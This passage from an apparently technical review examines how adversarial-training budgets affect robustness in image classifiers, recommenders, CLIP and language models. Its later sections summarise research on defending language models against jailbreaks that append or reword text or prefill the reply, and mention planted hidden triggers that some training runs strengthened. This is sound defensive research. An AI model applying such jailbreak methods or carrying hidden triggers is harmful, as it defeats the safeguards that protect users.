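The developer can measure V(h, S) but not V(h, T). For linear features and a single norm, one follows from the other. Let h(x) = Wx + b, and let the attacker make any change of size up to ε. Two allowed versions of an image can differ by any z of size up to 2ε, and their features then differ by Wz. The variation is therefore

V = 2ε · K

where K is the largest value of ‖Wz‖₂ over changes z of size 1. K doesn't depend on ε, so variation is proportional to the budget. (This ignores the limits on pixel values, which can only make V smaller.) The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 has K = 3.5 under L∞, so its variation is 0.7 at a budget of 0.1 and 1.4 at 0.2. Halving the variation at the training budget halves it at every other budget too.

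For linear features, this reasoning extends to a change of norm, because each region fits inside an enlarged copy of the other. L∞ changes of 8/255 fit inside an L2 budget of 1.74, so if a developer trains at L2 0.5 and the attacker uses those L∞ changes, the variation is at most 1.74/0.5, or about 3.5, times as large. If the developer instead trains at L∞ 8/255 and the attacker uses L2 changes of 0.5, those changes fit inside an L∞ budget of 0.5, and the variation is at most about 16 times as large.

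Dai and colleagues define an expansion function as a limit on target variation that depends on source variation. It must increase with source variation and approach zero as source variation does. They prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear features and any two such norms, under a condition on W. If the source contains only the unaltered image, there is generally no expansion function, because source variation is always zero however much the features change under attack. Ordinary training therefore gives no information about variation.

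For deep networks, they have measurements but no proof. They trained 15 versions of an 18-layer network for each of two sources, L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5, and saved each one repeatedly during training. For each of the four source-target pairs they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above the variation of all 315 saved networks.

### Penalising variation

If target variation rises and falls with source variation, a developer can reduce both by penalising the one that is measurable. Dai and colleagues add this to the training objective:

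average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of the loss at x′ + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, PGD moves two altered copies of the image at once to drive their features apart, which slows training. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack for the norm-bounded attacks. The spatial attack shifts pixels to warp the image slightly. Each target also includes the training attack, and the last column combines all of them with a recolouring attack.

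| Training attack | Penalty | No attack | Training attack | L∞ at 12/255 | L2 at 1 | Spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ at 8/255 | None | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L∞ at 8/255 | λ = 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| L2 at 0.5 | None | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2 at 0.5 | λ = 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

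With L2 training, the penalty is worthwhile for anyone worried about spatial attacks, since it lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points and raises accuracy under those attacks by 33.6 points. With L∞ training, it lowers clean accuracy by 9.9 points, slightly lowers accuracy against the L2 attack, and raises accuracy against attacks at 12/255 by 5.6 points. If every attack were at 12/255, overall accuracy would rise only once attackers altered about 64% of inputs. Clean accuracy fell even more for a wide residual network, from 85.93% to 72.73%.

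A developer willing to lose those 10 points of clean accuracy could instead have trained with a larger budget. The table doesn't include that comparison, but Dai and colleagues' experiments with perceptual adversarial training do. This method uses LPIPS, the learned measure of how different two images look, to limit changes to the image. The last column below is accuracy under a combination of L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks.

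| LPIPS training budget | Penalty | No attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 86.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% |
| 1 | None | 71.6% | 27.8% |
| 1 | λ = 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% |

Doubling the budget raises accuracy under attack by 25.7 points and lowers accuracy without an attack by 15.0. Penalising variation raises accuracy under attack by nearly as much, 22.8 points, and lowers accuracy without an attack by only 1.5. This is the best evidence that the penalty does something a larger budget doesn't. Part of the gain comes from giving up norm-bounded robustness, since accuracy fell from 38.8% to 31.4% under L∞ attacks at 8/255 while it rose from 5.8% to 44.9% under spatial attacks.

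### What the bound leaves unknown

The theorem requires variation over the target set to be small, which a developer can't measure without knowing the target. Using variation over the source set instead requires an expansion function, whose slope also depends on the target. A developer who has never considered rotations therefore can't find the slope for them.

A small gap also doesn't mean a low loss. The failed MNIST networks that give every image the same label have almost no variation or gap under any threat model. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may be a poor predictor of the loss under an unforeseen attack.

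They also leave open whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. The threshold filters in the 2017 MNIST network suggest that some networks don't have one. For a pixel that is black in every image, the earlier example filter, max(0, x − 0.35), has zero variation at an L∞ budget of 0.3 but not at 0.4. An expansion function must map zero source variation to zero target variation, so none exists for this filter. The MNIST network lost most of its accuracy between those same two budgets, and measuring the variation of such filters at 0.3 would not have revealed this weakness.

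## Fixed budgets in recommender, vision-language and language models

Developers also use adversarial training with a fixed budget on recommender systems, models that match images with text, and language models. In image classifiers, training below the attacker's budget usually lost more accuracy than training above it, and the best training budget was equal to the attack budget or somewhat larger. Recommenders and image-text models show parts of this pattern. Language models are harder to compare because their attackers change words, which epsilon does not measure.

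### Promoting a product in a recommender

A multimodal recommender uses past choices and each product's picture and description to predict which products a shopper will like. A seller could alter the picture or description of an unpopular product to get it recommended more widely. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) trained recommenders to resist such attacks at four budgets and attacked each recommender at all four.

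The attacks change embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other networks compute from the picture and the description. The budget limits the L2 length of each change to 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the embedding's length. These attackers are probably stronger than a real seller, who controls only the picture and the description, because many of the allowed embeddings may not match any real picture or description.

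The developer doesn't know in advance which product a seller will promote, so the training attack treats every product as a possible target. It pairs a product a user chose with one the user didn't, and changes both embeddings in a single step that uses the full budget to make the recommender rank them in the wrong order.

To test the recommenders, Xian and colleagues promoted 100 unpopular products, one at a time. They measured the share of users who had the product among their top 50 recommendations, before and after the attack. The attack gain is the relative increase in that share, so a rise from 0.5% of users to 1.5% is a gain of 200%. A lower gain means a better defence. The table gives the gains for the VBPR recommender on Amazon baby products, under a one-step attack.

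| Training budget | Attack at 2.5% | Attack at 5% | Attack at 7.5% | Attack at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 146% | 288% | 479% |
| 2.5% | 49% | 139% | 270% | 456% |
| 5% | 43% | 122% | 243% | 413% |
| 7.5% | 29% | 74% | 143% | 233% |
| 10% | 19% | 48% | 90% | 144% |

Xian and colleagues tested two recommenders on three product categories, and every increase in the training budget lowered the attacker's gain at every attack budget. Even against attacks at 2.5%, training at 10% did much better than training at 2.5%, and the smaller training budget barely helped VBPR on baby products.

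In image classifiers, training far above the attack budget eventually lowered accuracy under attack. Recommenders may differ because their robustness is measured differently. Robust accuracy falls when a network makes more mistakes on unaltered images, but attack gain measures only how far an attack moves a product. A recommender that ignored pictures and descriptions would have a gain of zero at any budget, even if its recommendations were bad.

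The drawback must therefore show up in the quality of ordinary recommendations, which Xian and colleagues report only for a training budget of 10%. They hid one of each user's choices and measured the share of users for whom it appeared among the top ten recommendations. For VBPR on baby products, this share fell from 5.03% to 4.76%, and for the other recommender, MMGCN, from 4.13% to 3.41%. Across all six combinations, it fell by 5% to 18% of its original value. A developer can't tell from these results whether a budget of 5% or 7.5% would have been a better compromise.

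Some of the percentage gains are very large because almost no users saw the products before the attack. On sports products, the attack at 10% raised the share of users who saw the product in VBPR's recommendations from 0.025% (about 9 people) to 6.5% (about 2,300), a gain of more than 25,000%. After training at 10%, the same attack raised the share only from 0.024% to 0.026%.

The one-step attack also makes some of the results unreliable. For MMGCN trained at 2.5% on sports products, the gain fell from 51% to 45% as the attack budget rose from 7.5% to 10%, a sign of a weak attack. On clothing, MMGCN trained at 10% had a gain of 29% under the one-step attack and 119% under ten-step PGD at the same budget. For VBPR, the two attacks gave similar results after training.

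The results also depend on how the training attack uses its budget. Changes to the picture and to the text often appeal to different users and partly work against each other. Xian and colleagues' training attack pushes the two changes in similar directions, which makes it stronger. With the training budget still at 10%, using this attack reduced the gain under PGD from 898% to 28% for VBPR on clothing, but made almost no difference for MMGCN on baby products.

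### CLIP at two attack budgets

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million images with matching text. It classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on. Several methods make CLIP more robust by fine-tuning it (training it further) on attacked images from one dataset. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) compares three of them. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet at L∞ budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, then tested it on 16 other datasets with ten-step PGD. The table gives average accuracies. They tested the networks fine-tuned at 4/255 only against attacks of that size.

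| Fine-tuning method | Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 40.25% | 26.54% | 6.51% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 35.57% | not tested | 10.03% |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 42.30% | 28.76% | 7.03% |
| PMG-AFT | 4/255 | 37.58% | not tested | 10.70% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 51.02% | 20.00% | 1.50% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 46.17% | not tested | 3.67% |

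Here too, underestimating the attacker reduced accuracy, by 18 to 22 points for networks fine-tuned at 1/255 when the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255. Fine-tuning at 4/255 recovered less than 4 of those points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5. If every attack were at 4/255, fine-tuning at 4/255 would raise overall accuracy only when attackers altered more than about 57% of images for TeCoA, 56% for PMG-AFT and 69% for FARE.

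Even these small gains are partly an artefact of averaging. PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes, accounts for about 40% of TeCoA's improvement at 4/255, even though TeCoA's accuracy on unaltered PCAM images is 50%, no better than chance. Without PCAM, the average gain from the larger training budget is 2.2 points instead of 3.5.

Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy much more than it did on CIFAR-10. TeCoA lost 21 points with a training budget of only 1/255. Some of that loss comes from fine-tuning on a single dataset, since fine-tuning on unaltered images alone lowered average clean accuracy from 61.51% to 55.80%. On the dataset used for fine-tuning, TeCoA's clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86%.

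### Changing the image back at test time

Xing and colleagues propose a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and has no training budget. They noticed that a little random noise moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean image's. Their test-time counterattack adds random noise to each incoming image and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, the method stops. Otherwise, it runs a few steps of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started.

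The defender's changes have a fixed budget of 4/255 whatever the attacker uses, but the number of steps depends on the attacker. With two steps, CLIP scored 39.17% under attacks at 1/255 and 59.75% without an attack. Against attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps and reached 20.63%, but clean accuracy fell to 55.99%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 49.39% with two steps to 34.00% with five. They recommend at most three steps when the attack strength is unknown, so the operator still has to guess how strong the attack will be.

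These scores are higher than those of the fine-tuned networks, but the test was easier. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that a counterattack would follow, whereas those attacking the fine-tuned networks had full knowledge of the defence. Xing and colleagues outline an attack that accounts for the counterattack but give no results for it. Attackers have often defeated earlier test-time defences by adapting to them.

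### Why a text attack has no epsilon

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into an embedding. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway, for example by adding text to the request or rewording it.

Searching for such prompts during training is slow because the attack has to try discrete combinations of tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead let the training attack move each prompt token's embedding by an L2 distance of up to ε. The attack can then follow gradients, as it does for images. This needed at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched for text.

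The two kinds of attack change a prompt in different ways. In a ten-token prompt, the training attack can move each embedding slightly, but an attacker who adds 20 tokens produces a prompt with 30 embeddings, which no value of ε allows. An attacker who replaces a token keeps the number of embeddings the same but moves one of them all the way to another token's embedding. If ε were large enough to cover every replacement, the training attack could turn any prompt into any other of the same length, and the model could no longer tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

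Most points within ε of a token's embedding don't correspond to any token. An image classifier robust at 8/255 is also robust at 4/255, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one, but this argument gives no guarantee about text. Developers have to test whether training on perturbed embeddings protects against jailbreaks, and they choose ε by what works in experiments.

### Choosing epsilon for embeddings

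Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average size of each model's token embeddings. The main text gives values from 0.05 to 0.1, but the appendix lists 0.3 for two of the models.

The training attack searches for changes that make a harmful reply more likely. Under those changes, the model is then trained to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations, and another uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

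The clearest comparison is between training with perturbations and training without them. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a small model from Google, with the second version of the method. With ε at 0.1, the success rate of an automated attack that appends text to the request fell from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without perturbations lowered it by 2.5 points, or one of the 40 test requests. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.9% to 37.5% with perturbations and hardly changed without them.

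They also trained seven Gemma models with different settings, including values of ε from 0.00125 to 0.3. The more robust models did worse on MMLU, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what ε did. According to the main text, a larger ε made the model more robust and less useful, but in the appendix, MMLU rises from 0 to about 0.39 as ε grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. Gemma scored 0.39 before this training, so that score would make more sense at the smallest ε. But the main Gemma model, trained at 0.1, also scored close to 0.39, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

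Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used an ε of 0.05 for six models. The table shows how often another language model preferred each model's answers to an older reference model's, and how often the attack that appends text succeeded.

| Model | Preferred, before training | Preferred, after training | Attack success, before training | Attack success, after training |
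|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% |

With the same ε, Mistral lost 75 points of usefulness and Qwen2.5 lost 14, although both became much harder to attack. An ε of 0.05 is evidently not a standard amount of protection the way 8/255 is for CIFAR-10, and a developer who copies it from one model to another could make the second far less useful.

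### What a larger epsilon does in a solvable model

Fu and Wang also analysed a simplified language model called a linear transformer. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each with an input x and an answer y = w·x, followed by a new input. The model has to infer w from the examples and predict the new input's answer. Training perturbs the examples' embeddings by up to ε, while the attacker changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ each. Training and attack also act on different things in real language models.

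They proved that the trained model's error under attack is at most

C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the σᵢ measure how much the embedding stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding, the first term shrinks as ε grows. Fu and Wang use this to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

Their formula for the trained model's answers shows what the protection costs. Suppose inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the embedding is the input itself, and the prompt contains many examples. The model's answer without an attack is then about

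w·x / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 0.5, the model gives 80% of the correct answer, with ε = 1 it gives 50%, and with ε = 3 it gives 10%. The attacker's influence shrinks by the same factor. At a very large ε, the model answers zero to every question, and no attack can change that. The linear classifier failed in the same way. The bound allows for this error because the constant C₂ doesn't shrink with ε.

The formula comes from minimising an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. Fu and Wang trained all six language models with the same ε, so their experiments don't test its predicted effect.

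### Perturbing hidden activations

In latent adversarial training, the attack changes a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues say they don't expect a real attacker to have access to these activations, but they hope that perturbing them will trigger failures that are hard to find by searching through inputs. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses the same kind of training, with a preset ε, to make language models less sensitive to harmless rewording.

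Casper and colleagues trained models at many values of ε and plotted ordinary performance against robustness. On ImageNet, the best trade-offs between the two all came from perturbing activations rather than pixels. The results for text were mixed, and some runs strengthened hidden triggers that the researchers had planted in a language model and were trying to remove.

Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a hidden-layer perturbation or to choose it in a principled way. Pixels all share one scale, but each unit in a hidden layer has its own typical range, so the same change can be trivial for one unit and extreme for another. They tried a distance measure that corrects for these ranges, but it made no clear difference.

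In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once, each with its own L2 limit, and chose the limits by trying different values. They compared ordinary refusal training of Llama 3 8B with a version that perturbed both embeddings and activations. One of their attacks, which writes the beginning of the model's reply, succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% with the perturbations added. The models' MMLU scores were 63.8%, 63.9% and 61.3%, respectively.

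Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained model. A developer cannot use its four limits on activations to predict which prompts will work.
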